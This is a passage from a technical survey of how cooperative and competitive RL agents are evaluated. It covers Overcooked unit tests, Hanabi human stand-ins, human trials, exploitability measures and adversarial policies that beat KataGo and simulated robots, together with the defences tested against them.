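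| What makes the situation difficult | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the kitchen | A finished soup is on the counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| The partner's behaviour | The agent is blocking its partner's path | Move out of the way |
| Behaviour that takes time to recognise | The partner has stopped moving | Take over the partner's tasks |

Knott and colleagues first listed unusual situations, then watched and played with trained agents to find more. They kept only situations where the right response was obvious to a person, and created several versions of each by moving the cooks and objects. Each agent attempted each test 50 times, and its score was the proportion of successes.

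They compared these scores with the average reward in ordinary games with 20 validation partners that the agents had not trained with. Ten partners imitated recorded human play. The other ten planned their actions by hand-written rules with human-like limits, such as pausing to think or sometimes choosing a poor action. Four kitchen layouts gave the following results:

- Starting training episodes from situations in recorded human games improved almost every category of unit-test score. The average reward stayed the same for agents trained with imitation partners and fell for those trained with planning partners.
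- With ordinary starts, agents trained with one planning partner and agents trained with one imitation partner earned almost the same reward, but those trained with the planning partner dealt better with unusual kitchen states.
- Training with a mixture of both kinds of partner significantly increased the average reward compared with training only with imitation partners, but left unit-test scores about the same. Knott and colleagues think the reward rose because the validation partners were the same kind of mixture.

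A developer who looked only at average reward would have rejected the varied starts and overestimated the benefit of mixed partners. The two measures sometimes agreed. Training with several imitation partners instead of one improved both, while training with several planning partners usually improved neither.

None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65 percent on the unit tests. Higher scores were possible, since a planning agent with its most capable settings passed 86 percent of the tests about kitchen states, 95 percent of those about partners and 75 percent of those that required memory. But the same team designed the planning agent and the tests, so these scores are only a rough check that the tests are fair.

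Which measure matters more depends on how much harm rare failures do. If a situation arises in one game in a thousand, a study with 100 games has about a 90 percent chance of missing it, but a product that plays 100,000 games will encounter it about 100 times. Unit tests can check how the agent handles that situation without waiting for it to occur. But they give rare situations as much weight as common ones, so an agent with better unit-test scores may still do worse in a typical game. Passing shows that the agent can handle the situations on the list, and Knott and colleagues stress that even a perfect score would not prove it robust. Their list also leaves out situations with more than one reasonable response, where differing conventions are most likely to cause problems.

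### Models of human play

A model trained on human games can be a more realistic partner than a short list of rules. The simplest approach is behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict what a person did in each recorded situation. During play, the network may make a mistake that leads to a situation missing from the records, where it is more likely to make another. An agent could therefore score badly with such a model because the model fails in ways that people do not.

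Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, tried to make sturdier human stand-ins for Hanabi. They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live and trained networks to imitate the players. They then improved the networks through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitated behaviour. The quantity that training minimises is

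(1 − λ) × self-play loss + λ × D(imitation, stand-in),

where D measures the difference between the two networks' action probabilities and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ at 0, this would be ordinary self-play, which could replace human conventions with arbitrary ones. With λ at 1, the network would have no incentive to improve on imitation.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked the results in three ways. They paired the stand-ins with the original imitation networks, tested how well the stand-ins predicted human moves in held-out games, and compared the stand-ins' style with that of the recorded players. The style measures included how much players knew about a card when they played it. These checks would catch a stand-in that had drifted from the recorded conventions, but they do not test whether people find it a realistic partner.

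The challenge has two stand-ins for human players in two-player games and two in three-player games. Researchers can download 3,079 of the human games for training, but can reach the stand-ins only through an online service. They must register each evaluation in advance and get 1,000 games for it. A public leaderboard lists the mean and median scores. These rules prevent researchers from training directly on the stand-ins or quietly repeating the test until they get a good result. An optional second test measures how well an agent predicts human moves in unseen games.

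Dizdarević and colleagues tried several existing methods, including Off-Belief Learning, Fictitious Co-Play and an agent based on the language model DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that building agents compatible with people is still a significant challenge with current methods.

A thousand games give a precise average, but for only two partners. All the recorded players used the H-group conventions, a collection of strategies popular on the website, and the released two-player games average 23.37 points out of 25. The stand-ins respond to what happens in a game, and players combine the conventions in different ways, so the stand-ins do not represent a single fixed style. But a good score with them is evidence about experienced players from this community, and may not carry over to beginners who have never heard of the conventions.

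### People

Testing with people avoids having to ask whether a model of human behaviour is realistic, but the results are noisier. In preliminary trials, Knott and colleagues found that people's behaviour varied so much that comparing agents would have required very large samples. One solution is to have each person play with every agent, so that a skilled player raises every agent's score instead of only one.

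Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* to test TALENTS, an agent that estimates its partner's type and adapts during the game. They recruited 119 people online to play a version of Overcooked with two recipes and bonuses for fast deliveries. Each person played three four-minute games in one of three kitchens, with a different agent in each game. The other two agents were GAMMA, which trains with artificial partners from a generative model, and an agent trained as a best response to a population of partners. The order of the agents was random so that practice did not consistently favour one of them.

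TALENTS earned significantly higher team scores than both competitors. People also rated it significantly higher than the population-trained agent for teamwork fluency and trust. The questionnaires also covered workload, coordination and satisfaction, with statements such as "I was the most important member of the team". Such questions matter because a patient person can produce a good team score with a rigid agent by doing most of the adapting.

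The effective sample was smaller than 119 because Li and colleagues removed games with inactive participants and questionnaires from people who failed attention checks. If the analysis covered all three kitchens, its degrees of freedom imply about 86 people for the scores and 64 for the ratings. Removing inactive players makes the comparison cleaner, but it also excludes a case that Knott and colleagues included in their unit tests, a partner who has stopped moving.

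Li and colleagues also slowed the agents to a human pace, because the game allows ten actions a second and people usually take three or four. This prevents an agent from winning through speed alone, though the researchers warn that it may interfere with long-term planning. People rated the slowed agents, so their ratings may not apply to an agent released at full speed.

TALENTS had one clear weakness with artificial partners, in the Forced Coordination kitchen, where each cook has separate duties. It averaged 56.6 points there with 12 held-out partners, compared with 78.5 for the population-trained agent, although both had trained with the same population. The human trial included Forced Coordination, but the reported advantage is an average over three kitchens and does not show whether TALENTS was also weaker there with people.

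A later study used a similar design in a kitchen where each cook sees only the nearby area. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, had 66 people play with three anonymous agents in random order, rate each one, then rank all three by how easy they were to work with. Their agent, PIP, tries to infer where an unseen partner is and what that partner is doing. PIP earned the highest reward, the most first-place rankings and the best rating in all six survey categories. It also had the highest average score with 12 artificial partners in every kitchen, but its lead over the next best method in Forced Coordination (25.4 points to 24.0) was too small to distinguish from chance.

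People can also struggle with unfamiliar partners. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compares two AI agents with human experts who had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. To make it harder to tell who was human, the researchers gave everyone random usernames and made the agents pause before acting. When paired with a varied group of unfamiliar partners, both agents scored higher than the experts. The experts had a clear lead when paired with other experts, but each group played few games and the error margins were large. Experts usually play with people they know and discuss their strategies between games, so the test took away an advantage they normally have.

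These studies support claims only about people like those recruited, playing the tested kitchens or games for a few minutes. In the Hanabi study, the best partner for experts differed from the best partner for everyone else, which the overall result would not have shown.

### Choosing the test partners

With artificial partners, an experimenter can choose a wider range than a small group of volunteers is likely to provide. Wang and colleagues designed ZSC-Eval to make this choice more systematic. It starts by giving a partner the game's normal reward plus bonuses or penalties for particular events:

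r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here r is the normal reward, φ₁ is 1 when the first event happens and 0 otherwise, and w₁ sets how much the partner likes or dislikes that event. One cook might prefer to fetch dishes, and another might prefer not to deliver soup. ZSC-Eval limits the size and number of the bonuses and keeps the normal reward, so that partners have preferences without trying to sabotage the team. A second agent, trained alongside each partner with only the normal reward, serves as an approximate best response to that partner.

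Wang and colleagues next select a varied subset of these partners by choosing ones whose best responses differ. Choosing the partners that behave most differently might not work, because two very different partners can have the same best response. For example, if one cook always collects onions from the left and another from the right, the best response to both may be to stay by the serving counter.

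They describe each best response by how often each event occurs when it plays, and calculate the similarity between every two responses. The diversity of the subset is the determinant of the resulting matrix. For two partners, if the descriptions all have length 1 and the similarity is s, this is

1 − s².

For two partners, the determinant is 1 if the responses have nothing in common and 0 if they are identical. In a larger subset, any two identical responses make the determinant zero, so adding a partner that requires no new skill has no benefit. Wang and colleagues also include saved copies from earlier in training.

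In Overcooked, this test reportedly gave results consistent with human evaluation. The designer must still list the relevant events, and the method assumes that a preference for those events can describe a future partner. That assumption may not hold for a person who changes plans halfway through a game.

The way an experimenter generates test partners can also favour agents that trained with similar ones. Li and colleagues created their 12 test partners by giving them preferences. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, the population-trained agent averaged 289 points when its training partners came from Fictitious Co-Play, but 640 when they came from the same preference-based method as the test partners. The test partners were new to the agent in both cases, but the 640 score is better evidence of how it would perform with more partners of that type than with strangers in general.

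### A bad agent or a bad partner?

A low score can be due to the partner rather than the agent under test. No agent can score well in Hanabi with a partner that plays at random, and a kitchen partner that never delivers soup may limit the team's score however well the agent plays. An average over several partners can therefore make a good agent look poor.

Wang and colleagues address this with Best-Response Proximity, which compares the agent's performance with that of an approximate best response to the same partner. A simple version of this comparison is the ratio

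J(π, q)/J(BR(q), q),

where π is the agent, q is the partner and BR(q) is the best response to it. If an agent earns 40 points with a partner and the best response earns 50, the ratio is 0.8. The same 40 points would be a much worse result with a partner who could help the team earn 200.

Canaan and colleagues did not train an ideal response to every scripted Hanabi partner, but their results still allow a rough calculation. The best score that any agent in the study achieved with a given partner is a lower bound on the best possible score with that partner.

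| Scripted partner | Average with the five Rainbow agents | Best score with any agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGGI | 4.20 | 16.85 | 0.25 |
| Internal | 3.40 | 13.67 | 0.25 |
| Outer | 5.70 | 15.65 | 0.36 |
| VDB | 7.92 | 17.23 | 0.46 |
| Piers | 8.13 | 17.23 | 0.47 |
| Flawed | 0.03 | 1.51 | 0.02 |

The ratios would be even lower if a better response exists. No agent averaged more than 0.02 points with LegalRandom, so those results are almost useless for judging the Rainbow agents. But the first five partners could score at least 13 points with a suitable teammate, and the Rainbow agents achieved less than half of the possible score with each, so bad partners explain only a small part of their failure.

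A partner's score with a copy of itself is a less reliable reference. Internal averages 10.20 with a copy but 13.67 with Piers, which tracks what its partner already knows and wastes fewer hints. An experimenter who used 10.20 as the maximum would overestimate how well other agents did with Internal.

Even the true best response may be too high a standard for a stranger, because it is already adapted to the partner's conventions. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes a 16-round game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob earns 1 point for guessing the number correctly, loses 1 for a wrong guess, and earns nothing if he passes. Both players see the number after each round. If Bob trained with Alice, he has already learned her code and can earn all 16 points.

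Suppose a new Bob knows only that Alice uses a different letter for each number. He should pass when he first sees a letter, because a guess would be right only a quarter of the time. When the third new letter appears, guessing and passing give the same average score. After that he can work out the fourth letter by elimination. Even with the best play his information allows, his expected score is therefore about 13, or 81 percent of the best response's score. He misses the other 3 points because he doesn't start out knowing the code, and neither player is at fault.

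Comparing several agents with the same partner helps show why one of them scores badly. If they all score badly and the best response to that partner does too, the partner probably limits the score. If only the best response scores well, the partner may rely on a convention that agents who haven't trained with it cannot discover in time. If another agent that hasn't trained with the partner scores well, the low score more likely reflects a weakness in the failing agent.

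Whether to keep bad partners in the test depends on who will use the agent. Flawed contributes little to an average of returns because even the best score with it is only 1.51, but it counts as much as any other partner in an average of ratios. That would be too much weight when testing a Hanabi program meant for club players. But if a kitchen robot will work with distracted beginners, removing every weak partner would leave out partners who resemble many of the people it will work with.

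## Searching for the co-player an agent handles worst

A fixed set of test co-players can miss a severe failure that only a few co-players cause. The risk is greatest when the failure occurs only if a co-player plays in a way that nobody normally would.

Another approach is to train a co-player to make the agent fail. The experimenter freezes the agent so that it stops learning, then rewards a new co-player for beating it or, in a cooperative game, for lowering the team's return. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that this adversary then faces an ordinary single-agent problem. It needs many games against the agent, but no access to the agent's network weights. After training, the experimenter runs games with the two players and records the results.

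### What a search can prove

If v is the value of a two-player zero-sum game for the agent's seat, the exploitability of policy π is

E(π) = v − (the minimum of J(π, q) over all opponents q).

A search produces one opponent, q̂. The agent's return against q̂ cannot be below the minimum, so

v − J(π, q̂) ≤ E(π).

Suppose a win earns 1, a loss earns −1, and the players swap seats so that v is 0. If the adversary wins 97 percent of games, the agent's return is 0.03 − 0.97 = −0.94, and its exploitability is at least 0.94. If the adversary wins only 30 percent, the bound is −0.4, which is useless because exploitability is never negative. Longer training or another seed might still produce an adversary that wins every game.

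### Exact and learned best responses

In small games, a computer can calculate the best response exactly. Lanctot and colleagues did this in a two-player version of Leduc poker with six cards, using a measure called NashConv:

NashConv(σ) = the sum over players i of [max over σ′ᵢ of uᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)].

Here σ is the set of all players' policies, σ₋ᵢ is the set without player i's, and uᵢ is player i's average return. Each term is the most that one player could gain by changing policy while the others keep theirs. If both players in rock-paper-scissors always choose rock, each could gain 1 by switching to paper, so NashConv is 2. Dividing by the number of players gives an exploitability of 1, though some papers call the undivided sum exploitability.

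In Leduc poker, an earlier method, neural fictitious self-play, reached a lower NashConv late in training than the methods of Lanctot and colleagues. But agents trained with the newer methods won more against a fixed set of opponents.

The exact calculation has to cover every situation in the game, which is impossible in Go or full-scale poker. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) replace the exact best response with a learned one in *Approximate Exploitability*. Their exploiter combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves, and uses the frozen agent's policy to predict that agent's replies. They checked the method in games where they knew the right answer.

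| Game | Frozen agent | Exact NashConv | Learned estimate | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | Trained | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |
| Leduc poker | Trained | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |
| Leduc poker | Random | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
| Texas hold'em, few bet sizes | Random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 99% |
| Texas hold'em, few bet sizes | Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 69% |

With an older method that relies on a hand-written poker rule, the result was 99 percent for the player that always calls but only 65 percent for the random player. Anyone who used only one of these methods would have underestimated one of the two players by about a third.

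Playing against a strong opponent can be even less informative. In Leduc poker, a nearly unexploitable player won 0.72 chips per game from the trained agent, while a best response would have won about 2.39. Like the even mixture in rock-paper-scissors, the strong player's policy is safe but does not fully exploit a weak opponent.

*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar result in a digital card game. Agents that were closely matched in direct play were 28 points apart against a learned best response. But the study trained only one exploiter against each agent, so part of the difference could be due to one search being less successful than another.

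One search by Timbers and colleagues also failed. Their exploiter learned to beat a chess agent saved after 50,000 training updates, but not one saved after 100,000 or more. They believe the exploiter never won early on and so had nothing to learn from. The chess agent was far from perfect, since it could not beat the stronger levels of Stockfish, a standard chess program.

They suggest recording how much training the exploiter needs as well as how often it wins. A strong chess player with one obscure weakness and a player that always resigns can have the same exploitability, but learning to beat the first is much harder.

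### Simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries to beat existing agents in four contests between simulated robots. Those agents had trained in self-play against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent as many.

In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary trained blocker won 47 percent of games, while the adversary won 86 percent. The adversary stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

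To test whether the runner was reacting to the sight of its opponent, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. The runner then beat the adversarial blocker in 99 percent of games but did worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78 percent. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the failure, because blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1 percent of games against the normal runner.

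The search was less successful in sumo wrestling, where a player loses by falling over. The adversary knelt in the middle of the ring, and one of the three trained wrestlers fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won 62 and 45 percent of games, less than ordinary opponents did. The adversary also did poorly when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that agents are easier to confuse when the adversary controls more of what they observe.

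### Strong Go programs

The robots were not especially skilled, so better training might have removed their weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* using KataGo, which learned through self-play and was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

Their first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo did not look ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13 percent as much computing as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under a scoring rule designed for computers. The Go exploiter that Timbers and colleagues trained also depended on how the computer scored the final board, and human players would have counted its games as losses. Such results show a real error under the training rules, but that error may not matter in human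 play.

Wang and colleagues therefore stopped KataGo from passing early, after which the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then repeated the search and found a weakness that did not depend on scoring. KataGo misjudged the safety of large ring-shaped groups of stones, and the new adversary won by capturing them. KataGo without the passing fix lost 97.3 percent of 1,000 games while examining 4,096 positions per move, enough to play much better than any person. At ten million positions per move, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

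Training the second adversary took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats strong human players, but amateurs can beat the adversary. This cycle is evidence that the search found a specific weakness in KataGo rather than a generally better player.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones.

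### Repairing the weakness

A developer can repair the agent by training it against the adversary, but then needs to search for new adversaries. Gleave and colleagues trained their runner against the blocker that lay on the ground, which cut that blocker's win rate from 87 percent to about 10 percent. A runner trained only against this adversary lost its skill against the ordinary blocker. A runner trained against both still lost 57 percent of games to the ordinary blocker, up from 48 percent before the repair. New adversaries beat both repaired runners at least as often as the original adversary had beaten the original runner, although they had to trip the runner to do so.

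Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for Go programs:

- **Practice positions.** KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games from positions where the ring weakness mattered.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** Tseng and colleagues started with the adversary that captured rings of stones. In each of nine rounds, they trained the defender against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved defender. The defender played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
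- **A different network.** They trained a new Go program with a transformer, in case KataGo's type of network caused the weakness.

The defences worked against old adversaries. After nine rounds, for example, the defender lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. The next table gives the results against newly trained adversaries. The 27 percent figure comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, and all the other figures come from Tseng and colleagues.

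| Defended program | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

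The win rates depend on the search for an adversary as well as on the defence. Different adversaries won 27 percent of games against the December program and 56 percent against the May program, so the increase does not show that KataGo became easier to beat. The separate adversary's win rate fell from 81 to 4 percent, which suggests that nine rounds of training made the defender harder to exploit when it looked further ahead. But the final adversary from those rounds still won 42 percent of games, even though the defender examined 16 times as many positions.

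Most of the new adversaries used variants of the ring weakness. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, KataGo's developer doubts that the differences between the variants mean much. People can easily see what the variants have in common, but the programs did not learn a general defence from the examples. One adversary found a different weakness and beat the December program in 91 percent of games when the program examined 512 positions per move.

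Since the transformer program had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. An agent that plays only copies of itself may never need to learn how to judge these positions. The team did not test other ways of training, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

### Exploiters inside training

A developer can also build the search into training from the start. AlphaStar's training league included exploiters, agents that looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. The main agents practised against saved copies of the exploiters.

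Lanctot and colleagues use a related method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It keeps a pool of policies, trains a best response to a mixture of them, adds that response to the pool and repeats. With exact best responses and the right mixtures, this eventually reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game, but it may have to add every possible strategy first.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the pool contains only rock, the method adds paper, the best response. In a game restricted to rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to choose paper, so the method adds scissors next. The pool supports the even mixture only once it contains all three. The agent's exploitability is 1 with one policy in the pool, still 1 with two, and 0 with three. Fixing one weakness may therefore not improve the worst case until the pool contains the right combination of opponents.

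Larger games have far more strategies than any league can contain, and the exploiters are only approximate best responses, so the main agents can become safe against every exploiter in the pool and still lose to one that the search missed. Finding exploiters also takes a lot of computing. In the nine rounds of Go training, the attacks used 18 times as much as the defences.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, in a two-player fighting game, a newly trained exploiter beat most agents trained with league training or PSRO less often than it beat an agent trained by a single-player method. People could still beat the tested agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and then kicking at the right time.

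*ApproxED* (2023) adjusts all the players' policies to reduce an estimate of exploitability based on learned best responses. It did better than earlier methods in games with continuous actions, but the estimate can still miss a weakness. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for an agent's failures by searching through game situations rather than by training a new opponent. This makes the search faster and lets it work with any type of agent.

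### Competent partners in cooperative games

In a zero-sum game, an adversary that lowers the agent's return also raises its own, but in a cooperative game it can lower the shared return by refusing to help. Suppose one of the two drivers on the narrow road can also park across it, which gives both drivers a return of −1. An adversary rewarded for the other driver's failure will always park. Every driver tested against it then gets −1, so the test cannot distinguish a good driver from a bad one.

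Requiring the adversary to do well with a partner of its own is not enough to prevent sabotage, as Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) show in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. They tested two methods that train agents to score well with their own partners and badly with others. In Overcooked's Cramped Room, these agents scored 220 to 240 with their own partners and about 1 to 2 with others. With others, they stood in front of the plates so that nobody could finish a dish.

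Lauffer and colleagues instead require the adversary to be a best response to at least one possible partner:

minimise J(π, q) over q, where q is a best response to some partner π′.

Parking across the road is never a best response to a driver who keeps left or right, so this condition excludes it. The worst remaining partner for a driver who always keeps left is one who always keeps right. The pair earns 0, and the first driver could do better with this partner by keeping right.

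To enforce the condition, the method gives the adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to maximise its reward with the manipulator. The manipulator adjusts its behaviour so that what the adversary learns will work badly with the frozen agent. After training, the experimenter discards the manipulator and tests the adversary with the agent.

The condition does not rule out sabotage, because a best response to π′ only has to act well in situations that it reaches with π′. With another partner, it might reach unfamiliar situations and do anything in them. Lauffer and colleagues reduce this risk by adding a little ordinary cooperative practice with the agent under test.

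In Cramped Room, they used this method to find a partner with which a self-play agent scored only 4.6, compared with 240 with its training partner. The agent relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, but the new partner went anticlockwise, and the two blocked each other. Kang and colleagues found only a moderate cross-play gap in this kitchen, so an average over partners from other seeds can hide a much worse pairing.

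The choice of search also matters. Lauffer and colleagues tested agents in a game where two players, who can't see each other's position, earn a reward for collecting coins of the same colour. In one search, they looked for a competent partner that minimised the agent's return. In another, they looked for a partner that maximised regret, which is how much more a second agent earns with that partner than the agent under test does.

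| How the agent trained | Score in training | After the return search | After the regret search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against competent adversaries | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against partners chosen by regret | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The self-play agent had the highest training score and looked robust in the return search, but the regret search found a partner that reduced its score to 0.16. An unrestricted adversary reduced every agent's score to 0 by collecting no coins.

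### Are such co-players likely?

One objection to these tests is that few people will behave like a trained adversary. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before their search. If one opponent in a thousand played like the adversary, a program that won 3 percent of its games against such opponents and 99 percent of the rest would still win 98.9 percent overall. For a program that club players use for practice, this average may be more useful than the win rate against the adversary.

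But the share of such opponents can grow once someone finds the weakness. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and learned to play the same way without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the method against several strong Go programs.

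Keeping a program private makes a search harder but does not rule out an attack. The KataGo adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it had never trained against. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, and a player that weak would normally have almost no chance against either program.

The objection is weaker when the search finds a competent partner. A person could easily walk anticlockwise around a kitchen without trying to make the other cook fail. For contorted robots and unusual Go positions, the risk depends more on whether somebody can profit from the failure. Gleave and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a rival cannot directly edit the market data a program receives but can place orders that appear in it.
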